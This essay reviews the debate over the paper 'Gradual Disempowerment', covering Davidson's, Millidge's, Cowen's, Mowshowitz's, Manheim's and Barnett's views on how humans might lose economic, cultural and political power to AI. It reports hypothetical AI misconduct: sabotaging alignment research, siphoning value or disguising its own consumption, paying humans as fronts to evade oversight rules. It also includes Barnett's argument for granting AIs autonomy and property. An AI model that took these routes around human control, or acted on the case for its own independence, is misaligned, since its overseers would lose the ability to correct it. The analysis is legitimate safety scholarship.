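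Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made the most detailed version of this criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He went through the economy, culture and the state in turn, and concluded that the scenarios he found convincing in the paper either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans.

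Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But for now, humans own all the companies, land and computers. If nobody pays AIs for their work, all income will come from capital, and humans as a group will receive all of it. Most people could still end up with nothing, because only a small fraction own much capital.

Companies might instead pay AIs. Davidson expects competition to push that pay down to the cost of the computers the AIs run on, because anyone can make more copies of an AI by adding more computers. An AI that spends its whole income on staying in operation has no money left to influence what companies produce. If AIs earned more than they needed to keep running, governments could tax them. For example, if AIs earned 600 of the 1,000 units an economy produced and human owners earned 400, a 50% tax on the AIs' earnings would raise humans' total to 700.

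One of Kulveit's co-authors thought the argument about subsistence pay would also wrongly imply that companies can never grow, because competition would force them to spend all their revenue on costs. In reality, some companies earn a little more than they spend, invest the surplus and build lasting advantages. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence level, though he expected them to come close.

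The same co-author pointed out that an AI business could disguise its own consumption as a business expense. For example, an AI that runs a shipping firm might buy far more computing power than the ships need and record it as an operating cost. This would shift part of the economy towards serving AIs, and a tax on profits wouldn't capture this spending. Davidson called the idea distinctive and interesting, and noted that the problem would arise even if AIs received no wages.

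Kulveit's reply to Davidson, *Also very rough response*, argues that property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, though people in Britain and the United States tend to think of them as very stable. People who live on dividends or on taxes collected from AIs would therefore depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more, when property already depends on the state completely. A co-author answered that someone who can work can survive losing their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. That seems right, and it means that a population of owners would have much more to lose from a single bad government than a population of workers.

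The co-author also doubted that ordinary people could invest in the right companies. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even though these companies were creating much of the new wealth. But another reader pointed out that the same rules would keep out most AIs, so they don't explain how AIs would get ahead of humans with AI advisers. If anything, the rules favour the few humans who can legally invest. This point supports Davidson, because it is a reason to expect further concentration rather than losses for every human.

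### What happened to the landed aristocracy

A more serious challenge comes from Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which the paper cites. Millidge tries to explain how the landed aristocracy lost out in the Industrial Revolution, an example Duvenaud later gave Wiblin. Factories, railways and canals needed huge investments, and landowners held most of the capital, so they should have been perfectly placed to profit. But within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant, in some countries without any violence.

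He gives five reasons, which build on one another. Capital shifted from farmland with predictable yields to factories with uncertain but much higher returns. A landowner could in theory have bought a share of every new industry, but most of the growth went to firms that didn't exist yet. Similarly, index funds hold today's large companies, and nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley. Many of the fastest-growing firms also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the gains.

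Investors also can't charge for value they can't measure. A landowner knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take almost all of the farmer's surplus. But he couldn't tell how much a cotton mill on the same land would earn, so the mill owner paid an ordinary rent and kept the difference. Millidge calls this value leakage and expects it to happen with AI businesses in industries that no human investor understands.

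Millidge's fourth reason is that even small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each "economic generation", the time it takes for new fortunes to replace old ones, they will have half of it left after 69 generations. Millidge thinks the real loss is probably above 50% per generation. At 50%, they would have less than 1% of their original share left after seven generations. Fast growth makes each generation shorter, so a change that took the aristocracy two centuries might take a few years.

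The calculation assumes that value passes only from humans to AIs. Suppose humans lose a fraction *a* of their share in each generation, but also receive a fraction *b* of the AIs' share through taxes or successful investments. Humans' share then settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*). If humans lose 10% and recover 5%, they keep a third of the economy indefinitely. Davidson's tax on AI earnings would make *b* large, so the outcome depends on whether humans can keep collecting it.

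Millidge's last reason is that owners have little control over what they own. Managers know the business, while shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies have no time to learn it. This gap in knowledge would be much wider if the managers were AIs that thought faster than their shareholders and worked in industries no shareholder understood. Millidge therefore thinks humans may lose practical control well before they lose formal ownership.

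Readers disagreed about the history. One said the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Others replied that this counts only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, about 2% of the population, and only a tiny part of that class still lives on rents. Another reader asked for statistics on what usually happened to aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, which would be more useful than examples of rich dukes or beheaded kings.

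The comparison has a bigger weakness as evidence for the paper. The industrialists who overtook the landowners were humans working for themselves. One reader said that having loyal AI would be as if aristocrats who held a given percentage of the capital also had that percentage of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. No landowner had such help. The history does show that a ruling class can lose its position without losing a war, so owning shares may not protect people. But unless AIs become independent enough to keep what they earn, it doesn't show that all humans could lose their position.

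Millidge more or less agrees. His remedy is to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, make transactions and support themselves economically. He would allow AI agents that do limited tasks for people, and he saw "little direct economic incentive" to build independent ones. This is close to Roger's condition about rights, though Millidge worries that companies might gradually give AIs more autonomy and that rules may be needed to stop them.

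### Cowen, Mowshowitz and who owns the AIs

Tyler Cowen disagrees with the paper for almost the opposite reason to Davidson, because he expects power to stay widely spread. In his Marginal Revolution post, he pointed out that people were already cloning DeepSeek, a capable Chinese AI model, for "ridiculously small sums of money". He asked why the future shouldn't be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human owners and checks and balances. He also asked when humans had ever been in control.

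Cowen's main argument was that, long before AI, any individual had almost no bargaining power against a society united against them. Yet societies hardly ever unite to rob someone who isn't a criminal, because people don't collude well enough. He saw no reason to expect AIs to collude better, since AIs in China and America seem unlikely to cooperate much. He thought a serious attempt to model worldwide collusion among AIs would point to "checks and balances forever".

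In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that collusion is irrelevant and that the word doesn't appear in the paper. He suggested that the paper needed a seventh claim to make this clear, namely that owners will increasingly set up AI systems to act without anyone's direct control, because systems that have to wait for their owners are less efficient. People will give an AI a goal and leave it free to gather resources and pursue that goal, and those who keep closer control will lose to those who don't.

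Mowshowitz accepts Cowen's decentralised future, in which everyone has their own obedient and extremely capable AI, but thinks it leads to gradual disempowerment. He argues that humans, rather than AIs, will have to collude if they want to keep any influence in the long run, by agreeing on limits that no competitor breaks. He thinks competition among AIs wouldn't protect people, just as checks and balances among humans don't give monkeys what they want.

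This answers Cowen's argument as he stated it. His lone individual is safe partly because other people gain from trading with him or employing him, and the paper is about what happens when they no longer gain from either. They could then ignore him and outbid him for land without conspiring against him.

But Mowshowitz's seventh claim combines supervising an AI with keeping its profits, and Davidson separates the two in his notes. Competition may push an owner to stop supervising an AI, but Davidson doesn't see why it would push the owner to let the AI keep the profits. He wrote that an owner could compete perfectly well by letting his AIs make as much money as possible for him "with 0 oversight". For example, a woman who owns a chain of restaurants might never hear from the AI that runs it. She would have no control over the menu, but she would still receive the money and could spend it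 as she likes.

Kulveit's example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, shows how even this could become empty. It and its predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect it in his name, but he has almost no say in what they charge or how the money is spent. The restaurant owner could lose control in the same way if the AI began reinvesting her profits for sound business reasons and then paid her an allowance. This raises the same question that divided Kulveit and Greenblatt, whether that could happen with an AI that is loyal to her rather than to the business.

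### Consumers and culture

Davidson's reply on culture follows from his reply on the economy. AIs may write most songs and stories, but if humans still have the money, they decide which ones sell. He grants that AI could exploit people's weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he argues that people who fall for it will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who do well by choosing things that help them flourish.

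Kulveit objected that this ignores where people's tastes come from. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what people want to buy. His example was anonymous accounts on X that people in India and Pakistan run for the small payments they earn from posts. He thinks these accounts influence Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

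Davidson found the example interesting but noted that humans would own the AIs that produce culture. A co-author replied that humans already own the businesses that produce clickbait, and that this hasn't stopped those businesses from producing it. The reply seems stronger than Davidson's point, because an owner who wants to make money has no reason to protect the audience.

Another reader was more hopeful. They argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to aristocrats, because no writer on the court's side was as witty. AI may make such wit less scarce. Even if people who favour human control fund only 1% of the AIs that write, those AIs might produce work as engaging as the other 99%, and readers who prefer the human side could choose it. This assumes there is a limit to how engaging anything can be, which nobody has shown.

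### Presidents, chief executives and kings

Davidson finds the paper least convincing on the state. He agrees that governments may stop caring about citizens whose work they don't need, but he can't see, concretely, how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would end up without power. He pictures a few dozen people in control of the leading countries and AI companies. Like Greenblatt, he expects aligned AI to warn them in time. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, they could also punish anyone who broke an agreement, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single encounter.

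Kulveit thinks this view misunderstands how states work. Officials in the United Kingdom do many things in the name of the King, who decides almost none of them. Kulveit expects governments to align their AIs either to the state as an institution or to a particular person, such as the president. In the first case, the humans in office would rubber-stamp what the AIs decided. The second would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist it.

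Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see this happening and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. There are many possibilities between Kulveit's two cases, since a constitution can divide authority over an AI among several offices, as it does over an army. The second case is itself an extreme form of power concentration, which Davidson considers the more likely outcome.

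One reader argued that kings are an awkward example because British kings didn't lose power through a subtle process. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI's execution in France was a warning to the rest. Later kings gave up their remaining power peacefully and kept their castles. The closest parallel with AI would be machines taking over some countries by force and the others then surrendering, which is much more like an abrupt takeover than the process the paper describes. The reader granted that persuasion also played a smaller part, because commoners wrote most of the best books and some aristocrats sincerely came to agree with them.

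Another of the paper's authors tried to explain how leaders could knowingly lose power. A leader might accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for 100 years, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Once some leaders accept, the others need more short-term power to keep up, even if they care about the distant future. Leaders who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

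Davidson suspected that this story involved misalignment, since a leader could presumably hand over to an AI that represented his interests. The author denied this, but then gave a different "true objection". He expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competitors will use unsafe AI even though someone knows how to build safe AI. This danger is plausible, but the author comes close to conceding Davidson's claim, because the AI that people use in this scenario is misaligned.

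### How much alignment the scenario needs

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said that the paper's argument holds if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that solving alignment would solve the problem if it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson found this distinction useful but still disagreed. Even if AI were aligned only in the first, weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

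Davidson did think there were coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that these were ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He has estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%, according to Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. One tenth of that would be 1%, which is small next to the other dangers but still very large for the permanent loss of humanity's future. One of the paper's authors similarly argued that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson edited his post to qualify the comparison.

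Davidson thinks the paper's scenario is most distinctive at a middle level of alignment, where AIs don't seek power but don't quite serve people either. He doubts that this level would last, because people would set millions of superintelligent AIs to work on alignment. Each would think more than 100 times as fast as a human, and so do at least 300 years' worth of thinking in three years. If the AIs were aligned enough to make real progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they made no progress, it would most likely be because they were sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of AI that deceives its developers.

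He mentions exceptions. The AIs might do whatever earns a reward, whether or not it helps, and neither solve the problem nor hide it. Alignment might also get harder as AIs and their tasks become more complex. Or companies might know how to build truthful AI and choose not to, and more alignment research wouldn't fix that.

A reader raised a different objection to treating misalignment as the real problem. Even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic, the reader argued, if companies and states still needed people. One of the authors agreed, and compared such an AI to the terrible governments that most people have survived because those governments needed them. So the loss of people's economic value that the paper describes could make an otherwise survivable misaligned AI fatal. Davidson could be right that misalignment has to be involved, and the paper would still have identified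 what makes it so dangerous.

### Davidson argues the other side

After raising his objections, Davidson tried to build the best version of the paper's scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting the leading companies' models for customers. In this scenario, the AIs don't seek power, but they pursue some worthless aims when they can get away with it, and businesses that tolerate this grow faster than those that don't.

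People who profit from the arrangement come to believe it is fine. They say it isn't their place to judge what AIs want, or that they don't care what happens in 20 years. They prefer AIs that agree with them, and companies stop selling the kind that gives warnings. Careful people who dislike this start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. In the end, an owner has to use AIs that siphon off more than 99% of the value they produce and return the rest to him.

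Davidson also gave reasons why leaders might fail to stop it. There could be hundreds of leaders involved, with ideologies that deny there is any loss, and they wouldn't expect to die from it. They would also struggle to verify each other's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect a rival's training data and code to confirm that the rival's AI will keep a promise. The rival won't allow this, because the inspecting AI might pass on the rival's secrets, and nobody has verified that AI either.

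He also sketched a shorter scenario in which alignment is fully solved. Companies might avoid truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and then deceive themselves about what they are selling. A few people would still want the truth and could invest wisely, but if they held less than 1% of the wealth, they would have little influence over the future as a whole, and they would be outvoted if humanity voted on how to use the resources of space.

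Davidson concluded that the scenario was coherent but not very likely. He expects AI to be honest in general because it has to be truthful wherever people can check it. He also noted that culture often changes because an older generation dies, which might no longer happen. One of the paper's authors replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and fall out of touch, and that the paper predicts the same for nearly everyone. The scenario, written by a critic of the paper, is the closest anyone in the exchange came to Roger's concrete story.

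### What would follow for policy

If the critics are right, power concentration and misaligned AI should take priority over gradual disempowerment. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, wrote that the danger of a small group using AI to seize power is comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. Superhuman AI seizes power in both cases, for itself in a takeover and for the group that controls it in a coup. 80,000 Hours also ranks extreme power concentration above gradual disempowerment, listing the first among its "core problems" and the second among its "emerging priorities".

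Measures against coups are also easier to specify than a plan to align a whole civilisation. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes that military AI should have principles against attacking civilians and should need several independent authorisations before any extreme action. *Gradual Disempowerment*'s proposal to keep humans involved in important decisions would do little against concentration of power, because a general who commands a robot army is a human overseer. This danger depends on which humans have control, how many of them there are and who can overrule them.

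Davidson also suggested a way to protect ordinary people's income from later governments. The state would tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. People would then own assets and wouldn't depend on yearly redistribution. The scheme protects their living standards better than their influence. If the economy grows by 18% a year, as in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, and people spend all their returns, their investments would stay the same size and their share of the economy would halve about every four years. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest most of their returns.

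Davidson argues for postponing work on gradual disempowerment because a slow problem gives people time to respond. By the time a coup or an AI takeover is visible, it may be too late, but people could watch a gradual process, understand it better than anyone can now and use powerful AI to help. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He considers it reckless to rely on AI to solve alignment, because that AI may not be trustworthy yet. But he called it a "great plan", by comparison, to solve alignment first and then ask the aligned AI about gradual disempowerment. His reservation is that people might take steps that can't be undone, such as releasing extremely capable AI to everyone, before they ask.

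Waiting is also riskier if power concentration is the main concern. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a co-author of the report on coups, described to 80,000 Hours a future in which the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. In that future, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in and influence what everyone believes. This could happen without a coup, and "Gradual Disempowerment" describes most of the steps.

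In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar considers the argument that power grabs are the most important route to concentration, because it is hard for one person to end up in charge without one. Even if that is right, she isn't sure whether to intervene early, when checks and balances are slowly eroding, or late, when the process looks like a power grab. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. It also advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly yet, because badly executed plans could backfire.

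## Views that the paper is too mild, or that the outcome could be acceptable

Greenblatt and Davidson thought "Gradual Disempowerment" overstated the danger, but Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was too mild. David Manheim thought its view of existing institutions was too favorable, and Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad at all.

The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "losing control" can mean losing the power to make decisions, the benefits of those decisions, or the ability to reverse the change if people come to regret it. People can lose one of these without losing the others. For example, a patient under anaesthetic makes no decisions during an operation, but may benefit greatly from it and can still refuse the next one.

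### Mowshowitz's two phases

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, where AI is better than humans at essentially everything, by a growing margin. Humans then have to either find a stable arrangement that keeps them in control or plan for a good future that they don't control. Mowshowitz thinks the second option is possible but very hard, and that the chances are especially poor if people lose control by accident.

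Kulveit and his co-authors described a "substantial risk", but Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome of Phase 2 and doubts that humans would survive it for long. He also thinks the argument doesn't need all six of the paper's claims. For example, he gives little weight to the link between paying taxes and having a say in government, and cites Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax, since those people could still vote. He thinks the paper's main omission is physical force. Governments have always had to reckon with people who might rebel or might not be around to do the work, and he expects AI to remove both worries.

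The seventh claim he wanted added to the paper, that owners will stop controlling their AI systems directly, rests on the cost of supervision. Suppose an AI purchasing manager makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs six minutes to check each one. One supervisor can check 80 in an eight-hour day, leaving 92% unchecked, so the company needs 12 or 13 supervisors to check them all. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the company needs 125, while a rival that checks nothing has no supervisors to pay.

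However, the company could limit its checks to the few contracts large enough to ruin it, which might cost very little compared with what the AI saves. Mowshowitz's assumption leads to a complete loss of control only if the big decisions also become too fast or too difficult for people to follow, as he expects they will.

He is equally pessimistic about agreements to limit the use of AI. If people can't coordinate to pause the development of more capable AI, he doubts they could coordinate to stop using it. Stopping its use seems harder, because every company and country would have to give up something that already works.

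One of the paper's authors was less sure, and gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own superhuman diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. But they might also rush to make binding threats first, to force the other states to give way, or the weaker states might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually disempower them.

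A commenter who liked the review worried that readers would take the phases as a timetable, with Phase 2 starting once alignment is finished. The commenter thought some of Phase 2 had already begun. On this view, people who build AI for their country may believe they are in control when national rivalry determines what they do, and this makes Phase 1 harder. Mowshowitz himself warned against assuming that Phase 1 will go well, and he considers living long enough to face gradual disempowerment the good scenario.

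### His objections to the remedies

Mowshowitz supports taxing AI revenue and sharing the proceeds, but expects it to be difficult. Once most people work under the direction of an AI, nearly all income will come from AI in some sense, and businesses can pass it off as human income. A consultant who charges $500 an hour to read out a chatbot's advice would look like any other consultant on a tax return. A tax on data centres would avoid some of this problem, because a data centre is hard to pass off as human labour. It wouldn't answer his other question of how such a tax would keep its political support.

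He has further objections to rules that require human oversight or bar AIs from owning property. Every country would have to enforce them. An AI could hold cryptocurrency or pay a person to act as its front, and he expects many people to accept such offers. Human overseers are also a weak point, because an official who doesn't understand a decision and knows that the AI is usually right has little reason to object. If she objects anyway, she slows everything down and her employer may replace her.

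Cultural norms in favour of human involvement have a similar weakness. They restrain only humans, and they hold against strong incentives only if other people can see who is breaking them and can punish the violators. Customers might notice a robot in the kitchen of a restaurant that advertises human cooks, but nobody outside an investment firm can easily tell whether its partners still choose the investments.

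Mowshowitz expects people to try most of the paper's other ideas, such as better forecasting and AI delegates, in any fairly normal future. He had already assumed this when he reached his gloomy conclusion.

These objections make a convincing case that none of the remedies would work permanently, but a weaker case against using the remedies to gain time. People evade existing taxes, yet governments still collect a great deal of money. If a rule that some people evaded still delayed the handover by ten years, people might learn enough by then to design a better one.

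### Whether people were in control to begin with

Manheim objects to the paper's starting point. He holds that bureaucracies and corporations were disempowering people long before modern AI, and that AI would continue this trend. In his view, people benefited from these bodies without controlling them. The paper's first claim, that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, would then describe the benefits correctly but make it sound as though people are in charge.

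The authors replied that these bodies still needed human staff. Suppose a bank adopts a policy of evicting tenants the day after a missed payment. Someone has to write the letters, answer the phone and change the locks, and some of these people will stall, make exceptions, resign or talk to a newspaper. The directors may never ask the staff for their opinion, but they can't go too far beyond what the staff will do. If AI does all of this work, the directors no longer face that limit.

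The reply explains why AI might be a break with the past, but human staff are not a very strong safeguard. Officials have carried out some of the worst policies in history, as the paper's examples of seized property and genocide show. The reply still answers anyone who concludes from Manheim's point that there is nothing left to lose, because even a weak restraint can matter when few others remain.

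Manheim's view may also be closer to the authors' than the paper's wording suggests, since Kulveit had told Greenblatt that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they control them. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the first claim. He thinks existing systems serve people badly fairly often, and that societies manage anyway because they produce a surplus large enough to make up for it. On that view, people could fare worse if the surplus later went to someone else.

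### Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment

Barnett (2025) set out his position in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, three weeks before "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and authority but live alongside AIs without violence or catastrophe. He wouldn't call it peaceful if AIs took all of humanity's wealth, or heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive.

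His historical example, taken from *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, is the decline of the landed aristocracy. Most of the new industrial wealth didn't come at the aristocrats' expense. Many of them invested in industry and profited, and many who didn't still lived better than before. Everyone else gained too, and few people today regret the decline. So a group can lose relative power while its members become better off.

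The other part of Barnett's argument is moral. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is satisfying the preferences of any being that has them. If an AI has a sophisticated mind and coherent goals, he sees no reason to deny it freedom just because it runs on silicon. Parents similarly accept that their children will grow up, pursue their own aims and perhaps become powerful.

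Barnett asks readers to imagine people who wanted to "align" genetically engineered children with their parents, meaning the children would exist only to serve the parents. Any child who developed a wish of their own, even a harmless one such as collecting paperclips, would be replaced or brainwashed. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks AI researchers propose something very similar for AIs.

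He also argues on practical grounds that an AI that can own property and pursue its goals lawfully has less to gain from rebelling, whereas one that people treat as a slave may see violence as its only way out. He accepts that caution makes sense at first and would extend freedoms gradually, with legal limits like those on human adults.

Commenters on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* pointed out problems with comparing AIs to children. Parents influence their children's wishes, but a developer can choose an AI's wishes much more directly. One commenter said that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had legal rights, Anthropic could get it to sign them all back by asking nicely. If the company that trains an AI also determines what it wants, respecting the AI's preferences may just give the company more votes.

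Another commenter pointed out that an AI might be very clever without being conscious. Barnett had argued that consciousness is widespread among animals, so it probably does something useful and might arise in AIs that do similar things. He also thinks preferences can matter even in a mind that doesn't feel pleasure or pain as humans do. Someone who believes that only experience matters would see no value in a future full of unconscious AIs, however many goals they achieved.

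Barnett had also defended peaceful disempowerment in the comments on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, where he said that people could broaden their moral circle as some aristocrats had. A reader asked whether this was "just complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over" and, if so, jokingly asked for all his possessions. The joke is a little unfair, because Barnett's principle covers minds of a certain kind, regardless of who takes over. But the reader also asked whether the AIs would include humans in their moral circle, and Barnett's principle can't guarantee that they would.

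### Whether humans would be like aristocrats

Barnett put the argument to the six authors in a comment on the EA Forum post by Kulveit and colleagues. None of them replied in that thread, but another forum user, Ian Turner, replied by asking what humans would have to trade if machines did nearly everything better.

Barnett answered that humans would have land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retired people do. He said the law would protect them, just as it already protects each individual from a society that could easily rob or kill them. Turner ended the exchange by asking whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. He also thought AIs would earn better returns than humans and might eventually own all the capital.

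The authors come closest to answering this in their summary, where they wrote that human flourishing takes substantial resources "in global terms", so a permanent loss of influence could plausibly lead to extinction. One of them expanded on this under Mowshowitz's review with a fuller version of the monkey analogy, in which some humans faithfully represent the monkeys and some monkeys even own index funds, but the monkeys still eventually have to sell the forest and then go broke paying rent.

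Barnett is right that the economy isn't zero-sum, but some of what people need is in fixed supply. Suppose a household's income grows by 3% a year, while the rent on the land that houses and feeds it grows by 10%, in line with a booming AI economy. If rent takes 5% of income at the start, it takes 36% after 30 years and 100% after 46. In year 30, the household still has over 60% more left after rent than it did at the start, so it might not see a problem. A household that owned its land would be safe for as long as the state recognised its title and didn't tax the land at its new value.

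The aristocrats' successors also had the same bodily needs as them, and industrial society needed people. A nobleman who lost his estate could take a job, and he had the same rights as his neighbours in a country with strong reasons to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If competition between countries produced democracy, as Duvenaud argues according to 80,000 Hours, many former aristocrats did well partly because the new order still depended on people, which an AI economy might not do.

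Barnett's analogy with the lone individual has a similar gap. Each member of society is also a lone individual, so nearly everyone has a reason to support laws against robbing one. AIs might be just as well served by a rule that protected only AIs. His best answer is that AIs who owned property would want secure property rights, and might not risk weakening them by making an exception for humans. That could protect humans for some time, although human societies have often kept property secure for insiders while taking it from outsiders.

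The comparison may also overstate human decline. One commenter on Barnett's essay noted that aristocrats lost their relative position because other people earned wages. Humans would start with all the wealth, and AIs might earn only enough to keep running, as Davidson also argued. If people can also build AIs that simply do what their owners want, they would have little reason to pay independent ones more, and humans might not decline at all.

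Barnett replied that alignment might fail in small ways, that an AI might outlive the person it served, and that some people might create independent AIs on purpose, much as they have children. He also thought early AIs could earn more than they cost, or that regulation could keep them scarce. So even his peaceful scenario depends on imperfect alignment or on people choosing to let AIs act independently.

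Millidge, who supplied the comparison, agrees with Barnett about living standards. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. But he expects humanity's long-term survival to depend on how fiercely AIs compete and how far they want the same resources as humans. Aristocrats did not have to worry that factory owners would take the oxygen they needed to live.

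### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson's point is narrower than Barnett's, because he still asks what would be good for people. He objected that "Gradual Disempowerment" seems to treat any handover of decisions to AI as a loss. He argued that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that a well-aligned AI could be better in all these respects, and that refusing to hand over decisions could then be "a grave mistake". The paper warned that institutions might come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson thought that view might be reasonable, and compared human decision-making to letting a 10-year-old make big decisions.

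He even suggested that handing decisions over to AI could increase people's effective control. For example, a city that wants cleaner air might get it sooner from an AI that understands traffic, heating and industry than from its council. The residents would make fewer decisions but get more of what they wanted. Whether that counts as more control depends on whether control means getting the results one chooses or taking part in the choice.

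A commenter on Mowshowitz's review described a version in which the two might not conflict. The commenter used "corrigible" to mean that an AI acts as part of its user, more like prosthetic legs than like servants carrying the user in a sedan chair. People with such AIs would become more capable while still making their own decisions. The commenter admitted that this was still a concept and far from a technical plan. The author who described the arms race replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective problems.

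Davidson's argument depends heavily on AI being aligned, and he said that good alignment requires more than an AI that isn't trying to kill everyone. Without strong evidence of deep alignment, he would want humans to keep ultimate ownership of any company run by AI. That evidence would be hard to get. People could judge an AI by its work in traffic or medicine, where they can check the results, but the most important decisions are about things that nobody will be able to check for decades.

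"Gradual Disempowerment" and Davidson may therefore disagree less about whether to hand control to AI eventually than about when it would be safe to do so. A company under pressure from its rivals won't necessarily wait for strong evidence. If it hands over control five years too early, it could do harm even if the same decision would have been wise later.

### Whether people could change their minds

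Keeping a human in charge does not guarantee a good outcome. One reader of Mowshowitz's review thought gradual disempowerment wasn't existential by itself, because even if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed nearly everyone who disagreed with him, humanity's potential would technically survive in him. Another reader found this disgusting. A human stays in charge in this example, but people fare far worse than in Barnett's peaceful scenario, where humans decide very little.

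One reader, who could imagine only a couple of tolerable futures, suggested that humans might live like housecats, among more powerful creatures that do incomprehensible things but mostly care for them. A well-kept cat has a pleasant life, but it can't do anything if its owner moves abroad or develops an allergy. The early benefits are therefore weak evidence that people should accept such an arrangement, unless they can also leave it.

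People might lose that ability well before they noticed any harm. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* includes an estimate from the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who thought human extinction was 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, was only one to five years away. Mowshowitz found this plausible and said the point of no return might already have passed. Nearly two years later, nobody can say whether he was right, because neither of them described an observation that would settle it. Such an estimate can't guide policy well, but it shows how a long and comfortable period could follow the last chance to change course.

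Duvenaud fears that people may stop wanting to change course. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he discusses how property rights could erode and why aligning AI to humanity may become unpopular. Barnett expects his own view to become more popular and regards that as moral progress, while Duvenaud would see the same change as part of the process he is warning about.

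They could both accept a slow approach. Granting AIs property and legal independence would be very hard to undo, since taking those rights back could provoke the conflict Barnett wants to avoid. If the AIs turned out to have no experiences or interests that matter, people would have given away their influence for nothing. If Barnett is right about AI minds, withholding the rights for some years would wrong the AIs, perhaps seriously, but people could still grant the rights later.

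## What evidence bears on the dispute

Nobody can yet observe an economy that runs without people, but both sides also make claims about the present. Kulveit and colleagues expect income to move away from labour, states to serve people less once they depend less on their citizens, and people to hand over their judgement without resisting effectively. Their critics mostly expect the income to go to human owners, and expect people to notice and respond. Some evidence now exists on each point, though few of the researchers who collected it set out to test the paper.

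### Where the income is going

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in US businesses outside farming received 52.7% of the value of what those businesses produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Across the whole economy, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

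"Gradual Disempowerment" called labour's share of GDP "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century. The official series for US businesses has been falling for a long time, though its levels aren't directly comparable with the paper's because the datasets differ. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, dates the US series' peak to 1960, and Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives its figure for 2000.

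| Quarter | Workers' share |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

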